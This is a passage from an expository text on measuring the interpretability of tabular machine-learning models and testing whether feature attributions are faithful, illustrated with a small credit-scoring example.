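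On six regression datasets, RuleFit, which feeds rules from boosted trees into a linear regression, was the most accurate algorithm but was neither stable nor simple. SIRUS, which keeps only rules that recur often across a random forest, was the most stable and did best overall. Simpler models tended to be less accurate. Margot and Luta did not tune the algorithms because they wanted to illustrate the score, not rank the algorithms.

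Because the score includes accuracy, a model can become more "interpretable" by predicting better, even if its rules are just as long as before. The stability term can be too low when columns are correlated. If the two bureaus always agree, one half of the data might yield rules about bureau A and the other half the same rules about bureau B. Stability is then 0 because the two sets share no rule, although both refuse exactly the same applicants.

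The simplicity term causes the most trouble, because it depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison. Margot and Luta state that the score only makes sense within a given set. The consequences are worse than that sounds, as an invented example shows:

| Algorithm | Accuracy + stability | Total rule length | Score without Z | Score with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
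| Y | 1.3 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Z | 0.1 | 2 | – | 0.37 |

X ranks above Y when only the two are compared. Adding Z, a tiny, nearly useless model that ranks last, moves Y above X, although neither X nor Y has changed.

Rule length also depends on how the rules are written. The lender's tree has three leaves, which become rules with one, two and two conditions, for a total length of 5. The same policy written as "refuse if A = 1; refuse if B = 1; otherwise approve" has a total length of 2.

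### Measures that work for any model

Leaf counts can't be used to compare a decision tree with a neural network, because a neural network has no leaves. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposed three measures that apply to both, since they need only the model's outputs on a table of data.

The simplest measure is the number of features the model uses. For each feature, the software takes a sample of rows, replaces the feature's values with values from other rows, and checks whether any prediction changes. If one does, the model uses that feature.

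Interaction strength measures how far the model departs from a simple sum of separate effects. To find a feature's separate effect, the method moves the feature through its range in small steps, averages the change in prediction at each step over the rows whose values lie near it, and adds up these averages. Let f₀ be the average prediction, and let f_add be f₀ plus the separate effects of all the features. Then

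$$\mathrm{IAS}=\frac{E\big[(f(x)-f_{\text{add}}(x))^2\big]}{E\big[(f(x)-f_0)^2\big]}$$

A value of 0 means that the features' effects add up, so plotting each feature's effect describes the whole model. The higher the value, the more those plots leave out.

Main-effect complexity describes the shape of the plots. The method approximates each feature's curve by line segments and counts the parameters c_j it needs beyond the starting level, so that a straight line counts as 1. It then averages over the features, with more weight on those whose effects vary more (V_j is the variance of feature j's effect):

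$$\mathrm{MEC}=\frac{\sum_j V_j\,c_j}{\sum_j V_j}$$

The two-bureau score uses three features and has a main-effect complexity of 1. Its interaction strength depends on the table. If A, B and C are independent and each equals 1 for half of the applicants, the variance of the score is 31/16. The separate effects of A, B and C contribute 9/16, 9/16 and 4/16 to this variance. The remaining 9/16 comes from interaction, so the interaction strength is 9/31, or about 0.29.

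If the two bureaus always agree, every applicant in the table has either both records or neither. Switching one record still changes the score by 1.5 on average, and 1.5 + 1.5 gives the correct three points for applicants with both. The interaction strength therefore falls to 0, although the formula is the same. This value is accurate for the applicants in the table, but it would mislead anyone asking what happens when only one bureau deletes its record.

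Molnar and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are more reliable and more compact when the model is less complex, so they do not treat low complexity as a replacement for such explanations. They search for models that keep the prediction error and all three measures low. The search produces a set of models with different trade-offs, and a user can choose among them without deciding how many features one unit of interaction is worth.

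A related proposal starts from feature importance. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainability for machine learning predictions using model-agnostic metrics*, most of whom work for the company Holistic AI, assume that a model is easier to interpret if a few features account for most of the importance. They scale the importances so that they add up to 1 and calculate how evenly they are spread:

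$$S_R=\frac{\sum_j f_j\log f_j}{\sum_j \bar f\log \bar f},\qquad \bar f=\frac{1}{d}$$

Here f_j is feature j's share of the importance and d is the number of features. The result ranges from 0, when one feature has all the importance and interpretation should be easiest, to 1, when all features have equal shares. Another of their metrics is the share of features needed to make up a chosen part of the total importance, such as 80%.

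These metrics apply to any model, but their values depend on which method supplies the feature importances. For the two-bureau applicant, the Shapley values (1.5, 1.5, 1) give a spread of 0.985, close to the worst possible, and all three features are needed to reach 80% of the importance. The ablation scores (0, 0, 1) give a spread of 0, the best possible, and a single feature is enough. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, so the differences come from the choice of explanation method.

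### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Computer science offers a more rigorous way to compare classes. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one class more interpretable than another if a computer can answer a given question about its models more easily. They considered models with yes/no features and a yes/no decision, and questions such as these:

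- What is the smallest number of features whose change would reverse the decision? For the refused two-bureau applicant the answer is 2, since she has to clear both records.
- What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, whatever the values of the rest? For her one is enough, because a single late-payment record ensures refusal.
- If some features are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to a given decision? With high debt fixed, the lender refuses three of the four combinations of A and B.

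A question is easy in this sense if the time needed to answer it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. It is NP-hard if an easy method for answering it could also be used to solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found an easy method. The corresponding label for counting problems is #P-hard.

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
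| Smallest change that reverses the decision | easy | easy | NP-hard |
| Smallest set that guarantees the decision | easy | NP-hard | harder still |
| Number of combinations with a given decision | #P-hard | easy | #P-hard |

One can reverse a linear classifier's decision with the fewest changes by changing the features with the largest effect first. Similarly, one can guarantee the decision by fixing the features that matter most until the others cannot outweigh them, even at their worst values. Ranking features this way does not find the smallest guaranteeing set in a tree, because a feature's effect depends on the branch. However, counting the combinations of feature values that lead to a given decision is easier for a tree, because each leaf covers a known number of combinations and one can add up the leaves. A linear classifier's weighted sum does not divide the combinations into groups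 that can be counted this way.

Neural networks are the least explainable, as most people would expect. Whether linear models or trees are more explainable depends on the question being asked.

Later work found more such reversals. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, found that for linear models it is harder to find features that suffice for all predictions than features that suffice for one, while the reverse is true for trees and neural networks. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, showed that when features are independent, SHAP values are easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees but #P-hard for the probabilities of a logistic regression. Explaining the sum inside the logistic regression (the log-odds) instead of the probability makes the problem easy again.

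These theorems are proven, but their relevance to explainability is open to dispute. They describe how the work grows in the worst case as models get larger, so a particular small tree may pose no difficulty. They also concern a computer's work, and a person can't add up 200 weighted columns instantly as a computer can.

### A regression and a tree compared

Suppose a bank trains two models on the same table of 200 yes/no columns, many of which are highly correlated. One is a logistic regression that gives every column a non-zero weight. The other is a decision tree that rejects an applicant only if she has a late payment, high debt and a short work history. The tree tests these three columns one after another, so it has three splits, four leaves and a depth of 3. Assume the three columns are independent and each is "yes" for half of the applicants.

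The tree outputs a refusal for one combination in eight, so the variance of its output is 7/64. Each of the three columns accounts for 1/64 on its own. The remaining 4/64 comes from interactions between columns, so the interaction strength is 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Measure | Logistic regression | Tree | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar chart | most explainable | less explainable | regression |
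| Herm's tiers (linear models, trees) | mediocre | high | tree |
| Size | 200 coefficients | 3 splits, 4 leaves | tree |
| Correlated columns in the table | same | same | tie |
| Features used | 200 | 3 | tree |
| Interaction strength | 0 (log-odds) | 0.57 | regression |
| Main-effect complexity | 1 (log-odds) | 1 | tie |
| Smallest reversing change | easy | easy | tie |
| Smallest guaranteeing set | easy | NP-hard as a class | regression |
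| Counting combinations | #P-hard as a class | easy | tree |

Margot and Luta's score is missing because it does not apply to a logistic regression, which has no rules.

Some of these results are artefacts. The tree and the regression tie on correlated columns because the framework of Huertas Celdran and colleagues computes that metric from the table, so the tree gets the same penalty even though its own three columns are independent. Their relevance metric also penalises the tree for ignoring 197 of the 200 columns. If the regression spreads its relevance evenly, each column has a share of 0.5%, so the metric classes all 200 as irrelevant. The hardness of finding the smallest guaranteeing set does not matter for a tree with three features, since a reader can see that a refusal requires all three conditions.

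The regression's interaction strength of 0 also holds only for the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and two columns each add 2. The first column raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and the second raises it from 0.88 to 0.98. The columns therefore interact on the probability scale, which is the scale most users see.

Measures of size do not capture the most serious problem with the regression. If two columns of late-payment records are almost identical, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give almost the same predictions as weights of 3 and −2, but the negative weight suggests that one of the records lowers the risk. The individual weights of such columns are easy to read but mean very little on their own.

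The tree is easier for a refused applicant to use, because it gives her three conditions and she only has to remove one. An analyst who wants to know how much a column matters across all applicants may prefer the regression, because it gives each column a single weight. This only holds if correlated columns have not made the weights meaningless. An overall score would have to average over these two needs.

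### The case for transparent models

Cynthia Rudin argues that only transparent models should be considered for high-stakes decisions. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, first criticizes the chart that plots accuracy against explainability. She objects that its axes have no quantities and that comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a recent deep network proves nothing about transparency. She also argues that good transparent models often predict as well as complex ones on tables with meaningful columns.

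One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its total rule length is about 5 by Margot and Luta's count.

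Rudin also argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the model, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a simple model that imitates a black box agrees with it on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten, and those applicants may not know that theirs is wrong.

This objection is strong against imitations such as LIME, but weaker against ablation and Shapley values, which do not imitate the model. The ablation explanation (0, 0, 1) accurately and completely describes what happens when one feature at a time is reset to its baseline. An applicant can still draw a false conclusion from it, but that is a mistake in how the explanation is used.

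Will Fleisher argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that post-hoc explanations can provide understanding even when they only imitate the model they explain. Scientists learn about the world in the same way from idealised models that misrepresent it, such as planes without friction. The comparison works best for a developer, who can test an idealisation and discard it. A refused applicant gets one explanation and usually has no access to the model, so she cannot find out where the idealisation fails.

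Whether transparency costs accuracy is an empirical question, and additive models provide the best test on tabular data. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values:

$$g(x)=b+h_1(x_1)+h_2(x_2)+\dots+h_d(x_d)$$

In a generalized additive model, unlike in linear regression, each feature's curve can bend or jump. Explainable boosting machines, a common type of generalized additive model, fit the curves with small boosted trees and can add terms for selected pairs of features. Without these pair terms, interaction strength is 0, but a table with many features still produces many curves, and some of them may be jagged.

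*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an additive model that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern arose because hospitals gave pneumonia patients with asthma more intensive care, which lowered their risk. Using this pattern to decide whom to admit could have led to deaths. Because the model was additive, doctors could see the asthma term and correct it.

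In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common models, including boosted trees, on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. The chart's smooth descending curve is therefore wrong for tables. A transparent model may still fall short of the best alternative on a given table. In *Beyond IID*, foundation models significantly outperformed all others on half of the datasets, so matching boosted trees no longer means matching the best model available.

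The two-bureau example shows how an additive model can be wrong about the scores but right about every decision. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the best additive approximation is

$$g=0.75+1.5A+1.5B+C$$

An applicant with one late-payment record and no debt scores 2.25 instead of 3, and a clean applicant scores 0.75 instead of 0. With the threshold still at 2, the lender makes the same decision about all eight, so it could adopt this formula as its model without losing accuracy. The explanation (1.5, 1.5, 1) would then be exactly right for every applicant with both records and high debt, and deleting one record would lower her score by 1.5.

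Rudin's proposal therefore seems right as a default for tables. A bank, for example, should try a good transparent model before deploying a complex one, and should have to show that the complex model predicts meaningfully better. When a complex model does predict better, refusing to use it also harms people, such as patients whom the simpler model misdiagnoses. If the complex model is used, someone has to explain it and assess how good the explanation is.

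### The same score for a true and a false explanation

Suppose the lender keeps the original two-bureau model but sends the applicant a made-up attribution, (0, 0, 4), which assigns the entire score to her debt. The counts of rules and features, the interaction strength and the complexity class all stay the same, because none of them takes an explanation as input. Munoz and colleagues' spread metric does, but it measures only how concentrated the attribution is, so it gives the false attribution 0, the best possible score, and the Shapley values 0.985.

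Measures based on a model's type and size also don't depend on who reads the model. A tree of depth 3 has the same depth for a loan officer and for an applicant who does not know what "revolving utilisation" means, and only an experiment with readers can show whether either of them understands it. The false attribution can be exposed by a different kind of test, which changes the input: setting C to 0 in the applicant's row lowers the score by 1, not by 4.

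## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Changing the applicant's row and running the model again showed that the made-up explanation (0, 0, 4) was not faithful to the model. Faithfulness tests use checks like this to score an explanation.

These tests do not depend on whether an explanation looks right, which is a poor guide to its faithfulness. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that an explanation's plausibility to people does not necessarily match its accuracy about the model. For example, a doctor who sees patient ID at the top of an explanation may decide that the explanation is wrong, when the fault is that the model relies on patient ID.

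### The common procedure

Ideally, one would compare an explanation with the true influence of each feature, but nobody usually knows what that is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, describe the common substitute, which is to remove features and observe the effect on the prediction. The metrics for attributions that *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) summarizes all contain some version of this check. It works as follows:

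1. Choose a set S of features.
2. Replace their values in the row, usually with baseline values.
3. Run the model on the changed row and record how far its output falls, Δ_S = f(x) − f(x with S replaced).
4. Work out the fall that the explanation implies. For an attribution, this is normally the sum of its numbers for the features in S.
5. Repeat for other sets and compare the two columns of falls.

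The two-bureau model has only seven sets to try. With the all-zero baseline, the applicant's score of 4 changes like this:

| Features removed | Actual fall | Shapley (1.5, 1.5, 1) implies | Ablation (0, 0, 1) implies | Made-up (0, 0, 4) implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
| B and C | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
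| all three | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

None of the three explanations is right in every line, and no attribution could be, because the first two lines require A and B to get 0 each and the fourth requires them to add up to 3. The designer of a metric therefore has to choose which lines to count and how to treat the errors, and the metrics in common use are based on different choices.

### Correlating the falls with the explanation

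Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed one feature at a time, measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlated the drops with the explanation's numbers. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists this metric under the name faithfulness estimate. If φ_i is the number that the explanation gives to feature i, then

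$$\text{faithfulness estimate}=\operatorname*{corr}_{i}\bigl(\phi_i,\ \Delta_{\{i\}}\bigr)$$

A value of 1 means that the falls increase linearly with the explanation's numbers, and −1 means that they decrease linearly.

For the applicant, the test uses only the first three lines of the table. The falls are (0, 0, 1), so ablation gets +1 and the Shapley values get −1, the worst possible score. Ablation's attributions are these same falls, so it gets +1 whenever the test uses the same baseline as the explanation.

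Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, remove several features at once. Their metric, now usually called faithfulness correlation, fixes the number k of features to remove and compares the sum of their attributions with the fall:

$$\text{faithfulness correlation}=\operatorname*{corr}_{S:\,|S|=k}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\ \Delta_S\Bigr)$$

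With k = 2, the falls for AB, AC and BC are (3, 1, 1). The Shapley values imply (3, 2.5, 2.5) and score +1, while ablation implies (0, 1, 1) and scores −1. Changing k has reversed the ranking of the two explanations, even though the model, the applicant and the explanations themselves are the same.

Only the signs of these perfect scores are meaningful. A and B are interchangeable here, so each correlation involves three points, two of which coincide, and can only be +1 or −1. Larger tables have too many sets to try. A table with 23 columns has 33,649 sets of five, so Bhatt and colleagues take a random sample of sets, and they warn that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate.

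Correlation also has two limitations, whatever the size of the table. It ignores scale, so the made-up explanation (0, 0, 4) gets the same scores as ablation in both tests, although it is wrong about debt by a factor of four. It is also undefined when all the falls are equal. For example, another applicant has both late-payment records but no high debt. She scores 3, and the lender refuses her. Removing any one feature from her row changes nothing, so the faithfulness estimate is undefined for every explanation of her refusal.

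### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with an average squared error, which they call infidelity. Lower is better. When removal means resetting features to a baseline, infidelity is

$$\text{INFD}=E_S\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\Delta_S\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where the average runs over whichever sets the evaluator has chosen. This exposes the made-up explanation:

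| Sets removed | Shapley | Ablation | Made-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| single features | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| pairs | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
| all three at once | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The last line, though, shows the risk of only removing all the features together. Any explanation whose numbers add up to 4 then gets a perfect 0, including (0, 0, 4).

Yeh and colleagues' own definition is more general. It draws a random change I to the row, which may shift values by any amount:

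$$\text{INFD}=E_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The term I^⊤φ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds up the results. Each attribution must therefore be an effect per unit. Suppose an applicant's income is 1,000 above the baseline and her Shapley value for income is −2. That −2 is the effect of the whole 1,000, so the value to enter is −2/1,000, or −0.002. An evaluator who enters −2 will calculate an implied change of −2,000 and wrongly reject a good explanation. In the two-bureau example, every change is from 1 to 0, so the Shapley value and the effect per unit are the same.

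The general form of the metric lets the evaluator reset features to a single baseline, to several baselines, or to a baseline with random noise added. Yeh and colleagues worked out which explanation has the lowest infidelity for each kind of change. It is ablation when the changes remove one feature at a time, the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with a feature) when they are tiny shifts in one feature, and the Shapley values for one particular distribution over sets of features. Each of these three methods is therefore optimal under a different version of the metric, even though they disagree with one another.

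With three features, the distribution that favours Shapley values gives equal weight to removing each single feature and each pair, and unlimited weight to removing all three, which forces the numbers to add up to 4. If we drop that last condition and average over the six smaller sets, Shapley values and ablation both score 1.5. The
explanation (0.9, 0.9, 0.4), which neither method would produce, does better, with a score of 0.6.

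### Scores that use only the ranking

Some metrics discard the explanation's numbers and keep only the order of the features. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from DeYoung and colleagues' work on text, where an explanation selects a set R of words. For an attribution, R is usually the k features with the highest numbers. Shanklin and colleagues state the two scores in terms of a score s(x), the model's support for the prediction under explanation, and for a table they become:

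$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x\ \text{with}\ R\ \text{replaced})$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x\ \text{with everything except}\ R\ \text{replaced})$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the prediction ought to collapse when one removes the features it depends on. Sufficiency should be low, because those features ought to support the prediction without help from the rest. For the applicant:

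| Score | Shapley | Ablation | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | 0 | 1 | ablation |
| Sufficiency, top feature | 1 | 3 | Shapley |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | 3 | 1 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency, top two | 1 | 0 | ablation |

A and B tie for first place under Shapley and for second under ablation, but choosing either one gives the same results. Deleting Shapley's top two features removes both late-payment records, and the model's score falls by 3. Deleting ablation's top two removes debt and one record, and the score falls by 1. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the two explanations in opposite orders at both lengths, and each reverses its own ranking when the length changes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can produce opposite rankings, as the last two do for this small model.

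Because only the order matters, the made-up (0, 0, 4) gets exactly the same scores as ablation.

The word "sufficiency" also has a second meaning. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses it for the extent to which rows with the same explanation get the same prediction, so higher is better. Ablation does badly by this standard because it gives the same explanation, (0, 0, 1), to the refused applicant, who scores 4, and to someone with high debt and a clean record, who scores 1 and gets the loan. Shapley values measured against the all-zero baseline can never fail in this way, since they add up to the score, and rows with the same values therefore get the same prediction. Whether a high sufficiency score is good depends on which meaning a report uses.

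The scores that benchmarks for tables use most directly in this family are the prediction gaps. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark of explanation methods on tabular data, include both. PGI, the prediction gap on important features, is the average change in the output when one perturbs the top k features. PGU is the average change when one perturbs the others:

$$\text{PGI}=E_{x'\sim\,\text{perturb top }k}\bigl[\,|f(x)-f(x')|\,\bigr]$$

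$$\text{PGU}=E_{x'\sim\,\text{perturb the rest}}\bigl[\,|f(x)-f(x')|\,\bigr]$$

According to *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP* (2024), a faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. If we perturb features by resetting them to the baseline, PGI equals comprehensiveness and PGU equals sufficiency for the applicant. Users often combine the results for different k into the area under a curve, which hides the reversals at individual values of k. Averaged over the top one, two and three features, PGI is 2.33 for Shapley and 2 for ablation, and PGU is 0.67 for Shapley and 1 for ablation. Shapley does better on both averages, even though it does worse on PGI at k = 1 and on PGU at k = 2.

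According to *In-Context Explainers* (2023), the usual perturbation for tables is random noise added to the values, whereas the corresponding scores for text remove words. The evaluator has to choose how much noise to add, and Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, show that this choice can determine whether PGI separates a correct explanation from a wrong one. Their model has two features and predicts 1 whenever the first is above 0, so a correct explanation ranks the first feature higher. They test a row where both features equal 2. Perturbing the second feature never changes the prediction, so an explanation that wrongly ranks it higher gets a PGI of 0. Perturbing the first feature changes the prediction only if the noise moves it below 0. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens about three times in 100,000, so the correct explanation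 also gets practically 0. With a standard deviation of 2, it happens about 16% of the time and PGI distinguishes the two explanations, but many of the artificial rows are then far from any real data.

### Why the verdict reverses

The general reason, according to Yeh and colleagues, is that small sets test the importance of features individually, while large sets test their importance in combination. In the two-bureau model, each late-payment record is a backup for the other, so the three points appear only in sets that contain both. Ablation describes single removals exactly but leaves out joint ones. Shapley values average over cases with and without the backup, so they describe neither exactly, but they do better than ablation when the backup is gone.

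The right number of features to remove therefore depends on the question. "Would getting one bureau to delete its record help?" is about removing a single feature, and ablation gives the right answer. "What accounts for her score of 4?" is closer to a question about removing many features at once. An evaluator who keeps the software's default set size is choosing between these questions without realizing it.

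When no feature's effect depends on the others, as in a linear model, attributions measured against the right baseline fit every line of a table like the one above. The disagreement grows as interactions between features get stronger, and models with strong interactions are the ones that most need explaining.

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, selected 65 papers that evaluate explanations of tabular models without users. They report that a fidelity test adapted from other kinds of data was highly sensitive to its settings, so adjusting them often changed the results. A published score may therefore depend more on how the test was set up than on the explanation. Anyone who reports a score should at least state the set size, the replacement values and the number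 of features removed.

### What it means to remove a feature

Metrics "remove" a feature by replacing its value with a baseline, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* stresses that the choice of baseline significantly affects a metric's output. Besides the average of the training data, Bhatt and colleagues mention baselines from earlier work, such as a row for which the model's output is close to zero or one that a generative model has learned. Even a baseline that seems reasonable can make a test unusable. Suppose most approved applicants have high debt and the lender therefore uses (0, 0, 1) as its baseline. Resetting C then changes nothing, all three single-feature falls are 0, and the faithfulness estimate for our applicant is undefined.

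The three ways of defining v for Shapley values are also the main ways of removing features in a test. Sarpong and Commey write them as follows, with S now standing for the features that one keeps:

$$v_{\text{baseline}}(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here b is the baseline row, X is a random row from a reference table (usually the training data), and S̄ is the set of removed features. Marginal replacement takes the removed features' values from random rows, while conditional replacement uses only rows that match the applicant on the remaining features. The two methods agree when all the features are independent, but can differ widely otherwise.

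To see the difference, add a fourth column D to the credit table, which records whether a collection agency has contacted the applicant. Suppose that A, B and D always agree, that half of all applicants have a late payment, and that half have high debt, independently of the rest. The model is the same as before and never uses D. Now take two one-feature explanations of the refusal, a reasonable one that names A and a false one that names D, and calculate their sufficiency (lower is better):

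| Replacement | Explanation names A | Explanation names D |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1 | 4 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 2 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With conditional replacement, column D, which the model ignores, does as well as column A, which it uses. Applicants with D = 1 all have late payments, so someone who knows D can predict the model's score exactly as well as someone who knows A. The result is correct about the data but wrong about which columns the model uses.

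Baseline and marginal replacement suit questions about the model, such as which factors the lender actually scored. A US credit notice must state those factors accurately, so it should not cite D, which the lender did not score, however well D predicts refusals. Conditional replacement suits questions about what information the columns carry. For example, an auditor who suspects that the model's inputs carry information about ethnicity may want to give a column credit for the variables it acts as a proxy for.

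### Impossible rows

Baseline and marginal replacement, like the explanations they test, create rows that match no real applicant, such as A = 0 and B = 1 where the bureaus always agree. In real tables, they produce odder rows, such as an 18-year-old with a 20-year credit history. This is a serious drawback because the model never saw such rows in training, so training did not constrain its predictions for them.

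The consequences are worse than a bit of noise. Compare the two-bureau model with one that adds the three points only if both bureaus report the late payment:

$$s=3\cdot\max(A,B)+C \qquad\qquad t=3\cdot\min(A,B)+C$$

Every real applicant gets the same score from both models, so they fit the bank's table equally well, and training could have produced either. Their Shapley values for our applicant are also the same, (1.5, 1.5, 1). But under t, removing either record alone lowers the score by three points, so the falls from single removals are (3, 3, 1) rather than the first model's (0, 0, 1). The faithfulness estimate for the Shapley values is therefore −1 under the first model and +1 under t. When features are removed in pairs, the falls under t are (3, 4, 4), and the two estimates are reversed. The same explanation can thus get the best or the worst possible faithfulness score, depending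 only on how the model scores impossible rows.

Rawal and colleagues propose that a metric should not change when the model changes only on rows unlike the real data, and they point out that PGI and PGU violate this principle. Impossible rows can lead to bad measurements, and explanations that rely on them can also be manipulated to mislead.

The principle goes too far for some purposes. If the applicant persuades bureau 1 to delete its record, her data become the impossible row (0, 1, 1). The first model still gives her a score of 4, but the second gives her a 1 and she gets her loan. Someone who wants to know what to change may care only about how the model behaves on rows that were missing from the training data.

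Conditional replacement avoids impossible rows, but it has another drawback besides giving credit to columns the model doesn't use. The evaluator has to estimate how the removed features are distributed among people who match the applicant on every other feature, and a table with dozens of columns may contain no such people. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead proposes a faithfulness score meant to withstand the shift from real rows to artificial ones.

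Rawal and colleagues' alternative, AXE, uses only real rows. For each applicant, it takes the top few features in the explanation, finds the other rows nearest on those features alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for these neighbours correctly predict its decision for that applicant. In the four-column table, an explanation that ranks A first passes, because the lender refused everyone else with A = 1. One that ranks C first does no better than chance, because the lender refused only half of the people with high debt. One that ranks D first predicts the decision perfectly too, even though the model does not use D. AXE measures how well an explanation helps someone predict the model, which Rawal and colleagues regard as the main purpose of explanations, but it cannot show which features the model uses.

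### Removing features and retraining

The remaining option is to retrain the model after removing features, as in ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019. The evaluator deletes the features that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model from scratch on the rest, and measures how much accuracy falls. A larger fall counts in favour of the method. Because the new model was trained on rows with those features missing, the test rows resemble its training data.

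But the retrained model is a new model, and it may use different features. Suppose borrowers default exactly when they have a late payment, features A and B both record late payments, and the bank's model uses only A. An explanation that ranks A first is correct. However, a model retrained without A will learn to use B and be just as accurate, so ROAR will rate A as unimportant. A is redundant in the table, but the bank's model relies on it. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework for comparing metrics because it changes the model, while the other metrics test a fixed one.

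ROAR also needs a single ranking of columns for the whole table, because one cannot delete a different column for each applicant and still train one model. It therefore scores a method's average output, so a method could score well even if its explanations for some applicants are wrong.

A recent application to tables shows both the procedure and its limits. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared five attribution methods on two public datasets, Adult Income (45,222 people and 104 columns after preparation) and Credit Card Default (30,000 clients and 23 columns). Besides SHAP and LIME, these were three methods that use a neural network's gradients, one of them Katakam's own. For each method, Katakam

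1. averaged the attributions over the training rows to rank the columns,
2. replaced the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of columns with their training averages, in both the training and the test data,
3. retrained the network and measured its accuracy on the test data, and
4. calculated the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of columns removed, from 0 to 50%.

A smaller area means that accuracy fell faster and hence that the ranking was better. The averages over four repetitions were:

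| Method | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's method) | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

No two methods differ by more than 0.010 on either dataset, and their ranking differs between the two. Integrated Gradients comes first on Adult Income and fourth on Credit Card Default. Katakam, of Credit Karma, reports that AGOP-IxG came last on Adult Income and concludes that all five methods find comparably important features.

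The results look less flattering when the areas are divided by 0.5 to give the average accuracy along each curve. On Adult Income, this is between 78.8% and 80.1%, compared with 81.5% for the original network, so deleting up to half of the columns, starting with the supposedly most important ones, lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points on average. For four of the five methods, accuracy rose to about 82% after the first 5 to 10% of columns were deleted. Katakam suggests that the retrained networks switched to correlated columns, which would explain why accuracy did not fall, but not why it rose. Perhaps it rose because the networks had fewer columns to overfit.

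The five methods account for all 200 of Katakam's retraining runs, so no run deleted columns at random. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the five rankings are equally good or whether ROAR would have given a random ranking nearly the same score on tables with this much redundancy.

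## Scoring stability and simplicity, and results on real tables

People want more from an explanation than faithfulness. A lender might accept that ablation and Shapley values each describe the two-bureau model correctly in its own way, then choose between them on other grounds, such as which gives shorter explanations or which changes less between similar applicants.

### Lists of desirable properties

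Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, drew up twelve properties of a good explanation and used them to sort the evaluation methods in 361 papers. Dembinsky and colleagues, who sorted the metrics from their 362 publications into 41 groups, use seven. Five of the seven have a close counterpart among the twelve:

| Nauta and colleagues | Requirement | Dembinsky and colleagues |
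|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true of the model | Fidelity |
| Completeness | It covers as much as possible of what the model does | – |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Consistency |
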